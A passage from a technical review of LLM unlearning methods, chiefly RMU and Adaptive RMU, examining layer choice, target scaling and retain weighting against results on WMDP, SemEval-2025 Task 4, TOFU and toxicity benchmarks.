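| 4 | 42.2 / 29.7 | 42.1 / 38.9 | 56.8 / 56.1 |
| 7 | 28.8 / 23.7 | 28.8 / 26.5 | 56.8 / 55.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 / 27.1 | 29.8 / 27.1 | 57.9 / 55.9 |
| 11 | 62.7 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 27.8 | 57.7 / 54.0 |
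| 13 | 62.1 / 35.1 | 38.4 / 27.0 | 57.2 / 40.9 |
| 15 | 63.0 / 31.7 | 42.4 / 29.3 | 58.3 / 55.5 |
| 18 | 63.8 / 37.3 | 44.1 / 26.8 | 58.1 / 57.4 |
| 22 | 63.7 / 49.6 | 43.9 / 27.8 | 58.0 / 57.8 |
| 26 | 63.5 / 58.9 | 43.8 / 43.8 | 58.1 / 57.8 |
| 31 | 64.0 / 64.8 | 43.9 / 44.0 | 58.0 / 58.0 |

Adaptive RMU succeeds most clearly at layer 18, where RMU has no effect. At that layer, Adaptive RMU lowers WMDP accuracy close to chance on cybersecurity and most of the way to chance on biology, while MMLU accuracy falls by 0.7 points. At layer 13, similar WMDP scores came with a 17-point drop in MMLU accuracy.

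Dang and colleagues report that, on average across the sweep, Adaptive RMU lowers biology accuracy by a further 13.1 points and cybersecurity accuracy by 3.6 at layers 3 to 10, and by 15.6 and 9.6 at layers 11 to 31. Averaging the draft's per-layer scores gives smaller reductions in three of the four cases: 10.2 and 3.2 points for the early layers, and 15.1 and 9.6 for the later ones. Their overall reductions of 14.3 and 6.6 points weight the two groups equally, although one has 8 layers and the other 21. Averaging the per-layer scores over all 29 layers gives 13.8 points for biology and 7.8 for cybersecurity.

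These averages exclude general knowledge. In the same per-layer scores, Adaptive RMU's average MMLU accuracy is 2.3 points below RMU's at the early layers and 1.9 points below at the later ones. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because RMU leaves the model nearly unchanged at deep layers, which preserves its MMLU score.

Adaptive RMU still fails at the deepest layers. At layer 31, the last layer of the network, the target is five times as long as the original activation, yet all three scores match those of the original model. If activations on the test questions had reached the target there, every question would have produced nearly the same output and accuracy would have been near 25%. Either 500 steps were too few to reach the target, or the model reached it on the research papers it trained on but not on short questions. Measuring the cosine with $u$ on both kinds of text would distinguish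 these explanations, but Dang and colleagues plot norms and cosines only for RMU. In either case, target length cannot be the only obstacle at depth, so norm growth does not fully explain RMU's failure there.

The shallowest layers show something similar. Cybersecurity accuracy at layer 3 is 43.2% with Adaptive RMU and 43.0% with RMU.

### Yi-6B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B

Dang and colleagues describe Adaptive RMU as effective with most layers. The count below uses their tables for three other models, each with 29 tested layers. The threshold for biology is a lenient 40% accuracy, compared with 63.7% to 71.2% before unlearning. For cybersecurity it is 30%, compared with 41.1% to 44.1%.

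| Model | Layers with Bio under 40% | Layers with Cyber under 30% | Bio under 40% and MMLU loss of at most 5 points | Largest MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 14 | 18 | 11 | 17.2 (layer 13) |
| Yi-6B | 17 | 16 | 9 | 14.6 (layer 17) |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 12 | 8 | 2.4 (layer 9) |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 17 | 10 | 23.6 (layer 11) |

For cybersecurity, the "most layers" claim holds on three of the four models. For biology, it holds on Yi-6B and Mistral-7B, narrowly fails on Zephyr-7B and clearly fails on Llama-3-8B. If general knowledge must also drop by no more than five points, no model passes at more than half of the layers. A stricter test for biology requires a score within the range of guessing. Nine layers pass it on Yi-6B, six each on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, and none on Llama-3-8B, whose lowest score is 27.8%. Dang and colleagues state in their appendix that early layers work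 better.

Llama-3-8B loses biology knowledge at the fewest layers and retains the most general knowledge, as one would expect if a $\beta$ of 5 were too low for it or an $\alpha$ of 1,200 too high. Mistral-7B seems to be the opposite case. At layer 11, its biology accuracy fell to 27.6%, but its MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.7% to 35.1%. These trade-offs differ so much that $\beta$ probably needs tuning for each model, much as $c$ does.

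The scores also jump between neighbouring layers. On Yi-6B, biology accuracy is 26.1% at layer 7, 63.3% at layer 8 and 26.2% at layer 9. On Mistral-7B, it is 27.4% at layer 17, 56.4% at layer 18 and 38.4% at layer 19. Activation norms usually change too little between adjacent layers to explain these jumps. Each table has one score per layer, with no repeated runs, so the jumps could come from an unlucky random direction, unstable training or something particular to the layer. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* says that scaling by the norm makes unlearning more stable, but that is hard to see in these results. Repeating the runs with new seeds could easily shift a layer count by two or three.

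These three tables contain no RMU scores, so they can show whether Adaptive RMU works on other models but not whether it improves on RMU there. The evidence for the improvement across layers comes only from Zephyr-7B.

Dang and colleagues also ran a harder test on Zephyr-7B, using Adaptive RMU to remove three MMLU subjects (school economics, law and physics) while keeping the others. At layer 7, accuracy fell from 58.0% to 27.0% on economics, from 55.6% to 26.4% on law and from 38.5% to 23.8% on physics, but it also fell from 58.9% to 39.4% on the remaining subjects. Among the layers that brought both economics and law below 40%, layer 18 gave the best compromise, and accuracy on the remaining subjects still fell by 11 points. Dang and colleagues call this excessive unlearning. They reused the biology and cybersecurity settings, including $\beta = 5$ and $\alpha = 1200$, so better settings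 might have done less damage. All these runs used Wikitext as the retain set. With biology and computing texts instead, the method causes little forgetting at nearly every layer.

### RMU kept one coefficient at every layer

The layer sweep ran RMU with $c = 6.5$ at every layer. Li and colleagues chose that value for layer 7, so the comparison there is reasonably fair. At any other layer, the sweep compares a method whose target scales with the activation norm to RMU with a coefficient chosen for layer 7. In units of the norm, the adaptive method's coefficient stays at $\beta = 5$, while RMU's shrinks as the layers get deeper.

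The natural baseline would be RMU with $c$ retuned at each layer. At layer 11, where the activation norm on Zephyr-7B is about 6.5, Adaptive RMU's target has a length of about 32. Dang's sweep of $c$ included 30 and 40 but did not vary the unlearn layer. A single run at layer 11 with $c = 32$ would have shown how much of the 24-point gap in biology accuracy comes from the coefficient being too small.

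Researchers who do tune the coefficient choose values far from 6.5. *REVS* (2024), which proposes a different method for removing sensitive information such as email addresses and social security numbers, used RMU as a baseline and tuned its learning rate, number of epochs, retain weight and steering coefficient. The unlearn layer was 7 in every case.

| Model | Information to remove | $c$ | $\alpha$ |
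|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Social security numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Email addresses | 1000 | 1000 |
| GPT-J-6B | Social security numbers | 1000 | 100 |
| GPT-J-6B | Email addresses | 0.161 | 329 |

The largest coefficient is about 6,200 times the smallest. These runs targeted single sensitive tokens, which is not the usual RMU task, and some settings may have scored almost equally well. Still, the runs show that a coefficient reused from another setup is a weak baseline. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* also tunes $c$ separately from the layer.

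The same figures suggest that the norm alone is not enough to choose the target length. On Llama-3-8B, the best $c$ at layer 7 was 1 for one dataset and 1,000 for the other. Activation norms at one layer of one model are unlikely to differ a thousandfold between two sets of short texts, so no single $\beta$ could have produced both values.

### The retain weight did not change

Lengthening the target also changes the balance between forgetting and retaining. For a forget activation of norm 30 at right angles to $u$, the initial loss is 942 under RMU and $30^2 + 150^2 = 23{,}400$ under Adaptive RMU with $\beta = 5$, about 25 times as much. Dang and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 1,200 for both methods, but preserving the initial balance would have required an $\alpha$ of about 30,000.

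The retain loss from a given percentage change in an activation is also larger at a deep layer, in proportion to $n^2$, so the norm cancels out and this imbalance depends only on $\beta$. Under RMU at norm 30, a retain activation that drifts by 3% of its length adds as much loss as an unmoved forget activation. Under Adaptive RMU, the drift has to reach 15%. Training can therefore disturb activations on ordinary text about five times as much before the retain loss carries the same weight.

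A weaker retain loss probably explains part of the MMLU damage at layers such as 13 on Zephyr-7B and 11 on Mistral-7B. It explains the forgetting poorly, because even with a lower $\alpha$, RMU would gain nothing by adding more than $6.5\,u$ to an otherwise unchanged activation. Adding $6.5\,u$ to an activation of norm 30 turns it by only about 12 degrees.

Running Adaptive RMU at layer 13 with $\alpha$ near 30,000 would test this. If MMLU accuracy recovered while biology accuracy stayed low, the reported losses would more likely be due to an untuned $\alpha$ than to norm scaling. If both recovered, the forgetting at that layer would have depended on damage to the model's handling of ordinary text.

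### One length per text or one per layer

Adaptive RMU scales the target's length with both the layer's average activation norm and the activation norm of each text. There is a good case for scaling by the layer average, but scaling by each text's norm appears to add very little.

Let $n_x$ be the original norm of text $x$, with mean $\bar n$ and variance $s^2$ across the forget set. If the model sends every forget text to the same point $p\,u$, the average loss is

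$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - \beta n_x)^2\big] = (p - \beta\bar n)^2 + \beta^2 s^2.$$

The best choice is $p = \beta\bar n$, the same target as RMU with $c = \beta\bar n$. The term $\beta^2 s^2$ remains, and the model can reduce it only by making the final activation length depend on each text's original norm. These differences in length would have little effect on later layers, since each one normalises its input.

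Partial convergence does not change much either when $\beta$ is 5, even if one text's norm is twice another's. For example, two texts might have norms of 20 and 40 at a layer where the mean is 30. Adding a constant target of length 150 in full, at right angles to each activation, gives cosines with $u$ of 0.99 and 0.97. Scaling the target to each text's norm gives lengths of 100 and 200, and a cosine of 0.98 for both.

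The published description does not make clear whether the experiments computed the coefficient for each forget text or reused one stored value. Dang and colleagues' formula and pseudocode compute a norm for each forget text. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, a later paper from the same group, describes the method in the same way. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), which uses Adaptive RMU as a baseline, describes it only as adjusting $c$ to the norm of the forget representation. But in their appendix on computing cost, Dang and colleagues write that the coefficient can be calculated in the first iteration and stored. If later steps reuse that value for new texts, the target has a constant length and the method is RMU with $c$ set to $\beta$ times the norm of the first batch.

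That reading would also make the claim of no extra computation true. RMU needs the frozen model only for retain texts, whereas computing a norm for every forget text requires running those texts through the frozen model too. At the first step, though, the frozen model and the model under training are identical, so the norm of the first batch can be computed without an extra forward pass. The thesis's claim that Adaptive RMU adds no forward pass can also hold for the per-text version, but only because its pseudocode for plain RMU already runs forget texts through the frozen model, even though the loss doesn't use the result.

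No experiment in the paper or the thesis isolates the difference between the two versions. A test would compare Adaptive RMU with RMU using $c = 5\bar n$ at each layer, with everything else the same, over several random seeds. Based on the algebra, the difference should be small. If so, Adaptive RMU's contribution is a rule for choosing $c$ from one easy measurement, which is still useful to anyone who applies RMU to an unfamiliar model.

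### The saving in search

Dang and colleagues argue that Adaptive RMU needs less tuning than RMU. They say RMU requires a grid search over both $c$ and the unlearn layer, while Adaptive RMU at a given layer requires a search over $\beta$ alone. For a model with $L$ layers, they say this reduces tuning by a factor of $L$.

That comparison is uneven. At a given layer, RMU also has to search over only one number, $c$. If the layer is unknown, Adaptive RMU has to search over layers too, because its results depend on the layer so heavily that skipping that search would be risky. With four candidate values and 29 layers, a full grid takes 116 runs for either method.

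Adaptive RMU saves runs only if a $\beta$ chosen at one layer works at the others. Four runs would then be enough to choose $\beta$, and 28 more would cover the remaining layers. The total of 32 would reduce the number of runs by a factor of about 3.6. The saving could be larger when norms vary a lot with depth, because the search for $c$ then has to cover a wider range than the search for $\beta$. Setting $c$ to a multiple of each layer's average norm would save as many runs without changing RMU's loss.

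It is uncertain whether one $\beta$ works across layers. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports scores for $\beta$ = 2, 3 or 10. At $\beta = 5$ on Mistral-7B, biology accuracy is 27.6% at both layer 5 and layer 11, but MMLU accuracy falls by 3.8 points at layer 5 and by 23.6 at layer 11. Using layer 11 would require tuning $\beta$ or $\alpha$ again, so most of the saved tuning effort would be lost.

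## Which layers to steer and which weights to train

The choice of layer still matters when the target is scaled by the activation norm. On WMDP, Adaptive RMU worked far better at some layers than at others, and Dang and colleagues recommend early ones. Among other groups, one chose layers near the end of the network, another recommends the middle, and a third spreads its loss over nine layers at different depths. The groups used different models, removed different knowledge and measured success differently, and any of these could explain why they disagree.

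### A sweep of every three-layer window

The most complete sweep outside WMDP comes from a competition, which Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*. The organisers took two OLMo models, open language models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them to memorise short stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Entrants had to make each model forget half of these documents and keep the rest. The final score is the average of three numbers:

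- The task score combines tests on all three kinds of document. For both halves, the organisers check whether the model can complete a passage and answer questions. They subtract the forget scores from 1, so that higher is always better, and take the harmonic mean of all 12 results.
- The membership score comes from a membership-inference attack, which uses the model's prediction loss to guess whether a text was in its training data. The attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a training text above a text the model never saw, so 0.5 means guessing. The membership score is $1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$.
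- The third number is MMLU accuracy.

*Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* describes a competition entry that used Adaptive RMU. The entry tried every set of three consecutive layers in the 16-layer 1B model and used the competition's retain documents in place of Wikitext. Its formula scales the target by each token's norm rather than each text's.

| Trained layers | Task score | Membership score | MMLU | Final score |
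|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.547 | 0.062 | 0.244 | 0.284 |
| 1–3 | 0.542 | 0.081 | 0.249 | 0.291 |
| 2–4 | 0.355 | 0.401 | 0.250 | 0.336 |
| 3–5 | 0.433 | 0.490 | 0.254 | 0.392 |
| 4–6 | 0.508 | 0.355 | 0.229 | 0.364 |
| 5–7 | 0.637 | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.419 |
| 6–8 | 0.597 | 0.416 | 0.250 | 0.421 |
| 7–9 | 0.616 | 0.332 | 0.245 | 0.398 |
| 8–10 | 0.631 | 0.362 | 0.265 | 0.419 |
| 9–11 | 0.574 | 0.471 | 0.264 | 0.437 |
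| 10–12 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.243 | 0.268 |
| 11–13 | 0.582 | 0.489 | 0.254 | 0.442 |
| 12–14 | 0.565 | 0.835 | 0.261 | 0.554 |
| 13–15 | 0.538 | 0.747 | 0.258 | 0.515 |

The team chose layers 12 to 14, which have the highest final score, and concluded that later layers are the better place to remove facts. But that window ranks first only on the membership score, and without that score layers 5 to 7 would have come first overall. The task score for layers 12 to 14 is 0.565, which ranks seventh of 14, behind 0.637 for layers 5 to 7. In the final average, the membership score gives layers 12 to 14 an advantage of 0.159 over layers 5 to 7, and the task score reduces it by 0.024.

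MMLU accuracy is near chance in every case, between 22.9% and 26.5%. Ramakrishna and colleagues note that the 1B model was already close to chance before unlearning, so the test could not show which windows damage general knowledge. In their appendix, they attribute better knowledge retention to the middle layers, but such small differences between models scoring near chance are weak evidence for that.

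The membership score also doesn't distinguish too little unlearning from too much. The 0.357 for layers 5 to 7 corresponds to an AUC of either 0.82 or 0.18. An AUC of 0.82 would mean the model still predicts the forgotten biographies much better than ones it never saw, which calls for a stronger forget loss. If the AUC is 0.18, the model predicts them much worse, and the forget loss should be weaker. The team tuned little besides the layers, so a middle window might have matched layers 12 to 14 with a different scaling factor.

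Neighbouring windows share two of their three layers, yet the task score drops from 0.574 at layers 9 to 11 to 0.282 at layers 10 to 12, then returns to 0.582. The score is a harmonic mean, so a single low result can cause such a drop. For example, the harmonic mean of eleven results of 0.7 and one of 0.05 is only 0.34. Each window was run only once, so the order of the middle windows means little. The membership scores of the last two windows, 0.835 and 0.747, are harder to attribute to chance, since no other window exceeds 0.490.

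### Late layers on the 7B model

The team names layers 24 to 26 as the best choice for the 7B model, but it ran its experiments only on the 1B model because it lacked computing power. The 7B model has 32 layers, so its layer 24 is at the same relative depth as layer 12 of the 1B model's 16.

The published 7B result contains an error. The team's table gives a task score of 0.387, a membership score of 0.872, an MMLU accuracy of 0.485 and a final score of 0.376, but the first three average 0.581. Ramakrishna and colleagues list the same entry with a membership score of 0.256, which does give 0.376. The competition's formula converts an AUC of 0.872 to exactly 0.256, so the team almost certainly printed the raw AUC. The mistake is easy to miss because other rows of the table hold converted scores. It makes Adaptive RMU appear close to gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget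 texts badly and has a membership score of 0.912.

At an AUC of 0.872, the attack still succeeds most of the time. Late layers therefore did well on membership inference in the small model but poorly in the large one, and the membership score was the only reason to prefer them. Nobody has published results for the other layer windows in the 7B model, so layers 24 to 26 could still be the best of several poor options.

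The official results also show that the entry was not selective. In the 7B test, it scored 0.994 and 1.000 on the invented biographies it was supposed to forget, but only 0.290 and 0.167 on those it was supposed to keep. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, from 0.494 to 0.485. RMU has to detect hazardous text before it can disrupt it, and two invented biographies with the same fields are much harder to tell apart than a virology paper and a Wikipedia article. The organisers ran each entry's code on documents the teams had not seen, and the entry's official task score on the 1B model was 0.412, well below the 0.565 from the team's own sweep. The membership score held up better, at 0.793.

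Another team in the same competition, SHA256, trained the first five layers, at the opposite end of the network. It used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much each part of a model contributes to its answers, and found these layers most relevant. It trained them to predict the forget texts badly and the retain texts well. On the 7B model, the entry had a task score of 0.964 and a membership score of 0.894, but its MMLU accuracy fell to 0.275, below the organisers' threshold of 0.371, so they disqualified it. The threshold did not apply to the 1B model, where SHA256 came second.

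So early layers can also give good membership inference scores, at least with a different loss. The damage to general knowledge was visible only on a model that had such knowledge before unlearning, which is a good reason not to choose layers from a sweep on the 1B model. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), by the team that placed second on the 7B model, argues that membership scores and measures of text overlap are not enough to show that unlearning succeeded. The team's entry had a task score of 0.944 and a membership score of 0.048.

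### Gradients at three depths

The final score of a run does not explain why one layer works better than another. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, look instead at whether the updates themselves point in a useful direction. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the forget loss changes any other quantity $R$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla R^\top \nabla L_{\text{forget}}$. They take $R$ to be the model's prediction loss on a set of texts $D$, and call the dot product the gradient effect, or G-effect:

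$$e(D) = \nabla_\theta R(D)^\top\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}}$$

$e$ should be clearly negative on the forget set, because the step then makes the model worse at predicting those texts. It should be zero or positive on all other texts. Adding up the effect over training gives a rough estimate of how much worse the model's predictions become on each set, assuming the weights stay close to their starting values.

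Wang and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B and TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned the model on all the authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them in about 60 steps. They placed the RMU loss after layer 11, 22 or 33, where 33 is the position just before the model computes its logits, and tried $c$ = 0, 1 and 5.

The deep position made unlearning unstable. At both the shallow and deep positions, the result depended strongly on $c$, and some settings had the opposite of the intended effect, so Wang and colleagues recommend the middle layers by default. They also found that the damage to other texts was about as large as damage to the forget set, much as with gradient ascent.

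This last finding probably makes RMU look worse than it is, because the G-effect here covers only the forget loss, not the retain loss. The analysis is good evidence about what the forget loss does on its own, but weaker evidence about which layer is best for the full method.

Their values of $c$ may also not be comparable to those of Li and colleagues. The formula draws each coordinate of $u$ between 0 and 1 and includes no rescaling to unit length. With 4,096 coordinates, such a vector has a length of about $\sqrt{4096/3} \approx 37$. If the code follows the formula, $c = 5$ sets a target of length about 185, and the instability at some depths could partly come from overly long targets.

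Wang and colleagues also tuned RMU at a shallow, a middle and a deep layer, with seven values of $c$ from 0 to 10. After each run they mixed the new weights with the original ones to recover lost ability and compare settings at similar levels of retention. Their main measure is extraction strength, which is high when the model can reproduce most of an original answer from a small part of it. The table gives the lowest forget score at each depth on Llama-2-7B, with the value of $c$ and the score on retained authors in brackets. The score on retained authors was 0.828 before unlearning.

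| Authors to forget | Before | Shallow | Middle | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.804 | 0.599 ($c$ = 0; 0.760) | 0.414 ($c$ = 10; 0.766) | 0.281 ($c$ = 2; 0.698) |
| 5% | 0.774 | 0.637 ($c$ = 2 or 10; 0.715) | 0.403 ($c$ = 4; 0.711) | 0.603 ($c$ = 4; 0.773) |
| 10% | 0.831 | 0.546 ($c$ = 10; 0.703) | 0.582 ($c$ = 7; 0.743) | 0.687 ($c$ = 0; 0.758) |

Forgetting is greatest with the deep layer when 1% of the authors are to be forgotten, with the middle layer at 5%, and with the shallow layer at 10%. The model, the kind of knowledge and the measure are the same in all three rows, so changing the amount of text to forget was enough to change the ranking.

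Some of these wins may not be real advantages. In every row, the depth with the lowest forget score also has the lowest retain score, which suggests that its run simply changed the model more. The clearest exception is at 5%, where the shallow and middle layers have almost equal retain scores but the middle layer's forget score is much lower, at 0.403 against 0.637. This is decent support for the middle layers, though only in the setting that the gradient analysis also used.

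The ranking changes again when the test uses rephrased questions. The deep layer then gives the lowest forget score when the forget set covers 1% (0.198) or 10% (0.219) of the authors, and the shallow layer gives the lowest at 5% (0.362). The coefficient matters about as much as the depth. At 1%, raising $c$ from 0 to 2 at the deep layer lowers the score on the original questions from 0.636 to 0.281, slightly more than the gap between the best shallow and best deep results.

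The best layer also depends on the model. On Phi-1.5, a smaller model, RMU at the middle layer left the forget score for 1% of the authors at its original 0.597 for all seven values of $c$, while RMU at the shallow layer lowered it to 0.408. Wang and colleagues used layer 21 on Llama-2-7B and layer 9 on Phi-1.5 for their main comparison with other methods.

### A toxicity direction for each layer

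All of these experiments apply the loss at one layer per run. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* applies it at several layers at once to make models write less toxic text. A loss like RMU's reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while the paper's new objective reduced it by 6–24%.

The method replaces the random vector with a direction that it estimates from data. For each chosen layer $i$, it trains a logistic-regression probe, a simple linear classifier, to separate toxic from harmless text using the activation of the last token. The probe's weight vector $w_i$ points in the direction that best distinguishes the two. Last-token activations gave more accurate probes than averages over a text. If $h_i(x)$ is the last-token activation of a toxic text $x$ at layer $i$ and $I$ is the set of chosen layers, the forget loss is

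$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{i \in I} \big(w_i \cdot h_i(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

The loss is zero when every activation is at right angles to its layer's toxicity direction. Squaring the dot product penalises positive and negative values alike and makes the gradient, $2\,(w_i \cdot h_i)\,w_i$, largest for activations that align strongly with the probe. A retain loss on Wikitext preserves the directions of ordinary activations, and the method adjusts the weight of this loss during training.

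This requires much less of the trained layers than RMU does, because the gradient points only along $w_i$. If an activation of norm 30 has a cosine of 0.2 with the toxicity direction, training needs to remove a component of length 6, whereas RMU with $c = 6.5$ would have to cancel nearly the whole vector. Long activations are therefore less of an obstacle at deep layers.

One layer is not enough, however, because the toxicity direction changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the probes of two layers is mostly below 0.5, with higher values among the late layers. If the cosine is 0.5 and an activation points along one layer's direction, removing the other layer's direction leaves 75% of the activation's component along the first. Later layers can also add toxic content to the residual stream after an earlier layer has removed it.

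The main experiments use nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. The table combines toxicity and general knowledge in one score, the share of non-toxic output multiplied by MMLU accuracy corrected for guessing.

| Model | Before | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Nine-layer objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
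| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The nine-layer objective scores highest on every model, but the gain is large only on Llama. Neither version of RMU improves on the original model. Adaptive RMU is slightly worse than RMU in all four cases, so scaling the target did not help on this task.

The ablation, also on Llama-3.1-8B, varies how many layers are used and which ones. With one or two layers, toxicity mostly stays near its original level. Groups of three or more reduce it further on average, though adding a layer does not always help. Toxicity varies widely among groups of the same size, and the choice of layers matters nearly as much as their number. The better groups tend to include middle and late layers.

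These results support using several layers, but they do not show whether the benefit comes from more loss terms or from more trainable weights. The ablation varies the number of "updated" layers, and each added layer seems to bring both. Training nine layers with the loss at only one of them would separate the two effects. The ablation also covers only the model on which the method works best. *MLLMEraser* (2025) reports a loosely similar result without training any weights. It adds a steering vector to the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, at inference time. Steering all 32 layers worked noticeably better than steering only the first or the second half.

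The loss at individual layers is harder to interpret. Late layers usually start with the highest loss and change the most, which the paper takes as a sign that toxicity is represented more strongly there. On Mistral-7B the loss falls fairly consistently across layers. On Olmo3-7B it rises sharply in late layers, and on Qwen2.5-7B some late layers end above 80. A loss of 80 means that $w_i \cdot h_i$ has a magnitude of about 9, so the probe would still classify those activations with near certainty unless it has a large intercept. Yet Olmo3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both became less toxic. Either the layers where the loss fell were enough to reduce toxicity, or the reduction has little to do with making activations orthogonal to the probes.

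### Letting a measurement choose the layers

A sweep needs one training run for each candidate layer. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid those runs by measuring something in the model first. Most use their own loss, so their results are only indirect evidence about RMU.

*FALCON* (2025) estimates the mutual information between a layer's activations on the forget set and on the retain set, a measure of how much can be learned about one from the other. It prefers layers where this is low, since training them should do less harm to other knowledge. For the WMDP texts and Wikitext, mutual information is lowest in early layers and higher in deeper ones. Li and colleagues also chose an early layer, by search. Gradients for forgetting and retaining also conflicted less at the layers with low mutual information. However, the measure depends on the retain set. Biology papers and Wikipedia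 articles differ in vocabulary and format, and these differences may be easiest to detect in early layers, so other retain texts could favour other layers.

*KUDA* (2026) ranks layers by their causal effect on the model's knowledge. In an ablation that replaced the selected layers with groups chosen by depth alone, the middle and deep groups in particular failed to remove the knowledge. This conflicts with the advice to use middle layers by default, although KUDA's loss differs from the one Wang and colleagues analysed.

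*TULIP* (2026) most directly tests how layer choice affects RMU, because it can keep RMU's loss and change only where it applies, selecting a layer for each forget text. With this change, RMU's forget quality rose from 0.088 to 0.394, while model utility fell from 0.942 to 0.937 (higher is better for both). *TULIP* attributes RMU's weak forgetting to its use of a fixed layer, which is the wrong one for many inputs. Three methods that normally act on the model's output probabilities improved in both forgetting and utility when they used the selected layers.

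If different texts use different layers, a fixed $c$ is unlikely to suit them all. Scaling by each text's own norm might then help, though it should add almost nothing when every text uses the same layer. Combining Adaptive RMU with per-text layer selection would test this.

Two other methods vary only which weights they edit. *GROM* (2026) edits the output weights of MLPs, the same kind of weights that RMU's released code trains. It chooses a band of layers by attribution, an estimate of each layer's contribution. Editing the same number of early layers destroyed the model's general ability. Editing only the last one or two layers of the band made the model forget too little, and extending the band toward earlier layers also gave worse results. Editing random layers did worse than editing the chosen band on all four benchmarks. The gap was only 0.042 in one case, but in another the result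 collapsed completely.

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) suppressed selected neurons in Qwen2.5-7B to make it forget 10% of the TOFU authors. Choosing neurons from the first four, middle four or last four layers gave roughly the same forgetting, but choosing them from the first or middle four severely hurt general ability. These results suggest that weights in early layers serve many purposes. Wang and colleagues reached a similar view after studying gradient ascent, whose G-effect was largest in the shallow layers on both the forget set and other text.

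RMU nevertheless trains early layers of Zephyr-7B and lowers the model's MMLU score by only about one point. Its retain loss probably explains much of the difference. Findings about which weights are safe to edit may therefore not apply to RMU unless they come from a method with a similar constraint.

### Knowledge, measure or coefficient

*Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* attributes the disagreement to the kind of knowledge being removed. It proposes that hazardous knowledge requires deep contextual understanding and is easier to remove from early layers, while facts such as phone numbers are easier to remove from later ones. The paper's layer sweep cannot confirm this, because the task score, which measures forgetting of those facts, was highest at layers 5 to 7, and the team did not report layer results separately for stories, invented biographies and real biographies.

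Results on other factual tasks don't support the proposal either. On TOFU, which uses invented authors, the best depth for Llama-2-7B changed with the number of authors. In the SemEval competition, SHA256 removed the same facts from the first five layers. Dang and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They used the same settings on Zephyr-7B for WMDP and for three MMLU subjects, and layer 18 was among the better choices both times. The evidence for a difference is stronger for toxicity, since RMU barely affects it on four models, but the nine-layer method changed both the target and the number of layers at once.

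The choice of measure has a clearer effect. The outcome of the SemEval sweep depended on it, and rephrasing the questions reversed two of the three rankings on TOFU. Testing after an attack can also change which layers are preferred. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) chose the layer for an additional loss by retraining the model on some of the forgotten text and checking what it recovered. On a benchmark built from books, middle-to-late layers such as 23 and 32 resisted this relearning best.

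The coefficient is the easiest of the three to test, but most published sweeps don't vary it. Dang and colleagues used one $\beta$ at every layer, and the SemEval team focused on the layers. Wang and colleagues varied $c$ at each depth, but they tested only three depths and ran each setting once. A more informative sweep would tune the target length and the retain weight at each layer, then compare layers at equal MMLU accuracy, using two kinds of knowledge in the same model. Until someone runs one, a published layer number is best treated as a starting point for a search on the specific model and forget set.

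## Other targets: per-feature, additive and concept vectors

Scaling the target or moving the loss to another layer doesn't change RMU's random direction. Other variants build the target differently. They may weight its coordinates by how active each one is on hazardous text, or add a vector to the original activation, whereas RMU replaces the activation. The vector can also represent a concept, such as truthfulness or refusal. At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, most of these targets lower WMDP accuracy about as much as RMU does, and the choice of direction mainly affects how the model behaves on other prompts.

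### Replacing an activation and adding to it

RMU's target, $c\,u$, does not depend on the original activation. An additive target, $h_0(t) + c\,v$ for some unit vector $v$, keeps the original activation $h_0(t)$ and shifts it by the same amount at every token. The table compares the two targets for an activation of norm $n$ at right angles to the vector.

| | Replace with $c\,u$ | Add $c\,v$ |
|---|---|---|
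| Forget loss at the first step | $n^2 + c^2$ | $c^2$ |
| What the trained layers must learn | Cancel the original and write $c\,u$ | Write $c\,v$ |
| Differences between tokens at zero loss | Gone | Unchanged |

Subtracting $c\,v$ would exactly undo an additive shift, but the shift still disrupts the model because the next layer normalises its input. If the original activation norm is $n = 3$ and $c = 14$, the new norm is 14.3, and after normalisation the differences between tokens are about a fifth of their former size. An additive target also avoids the problem of start tokens with huge activations, since every token begins with the same loss.

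CUT, the earlier version of RMU, was additive. Li and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", subtracted the second activation from the first, and added a multiple of the difference to activations on the forget set. On Zephyr-7B, this lowered WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3% and WMDP-Cyber from 42.9% to 24.9%, while MMLU fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. RMU therefore changed two things at once, using a random direction instead of a meaningful one and replacing activations instead of adding to them.

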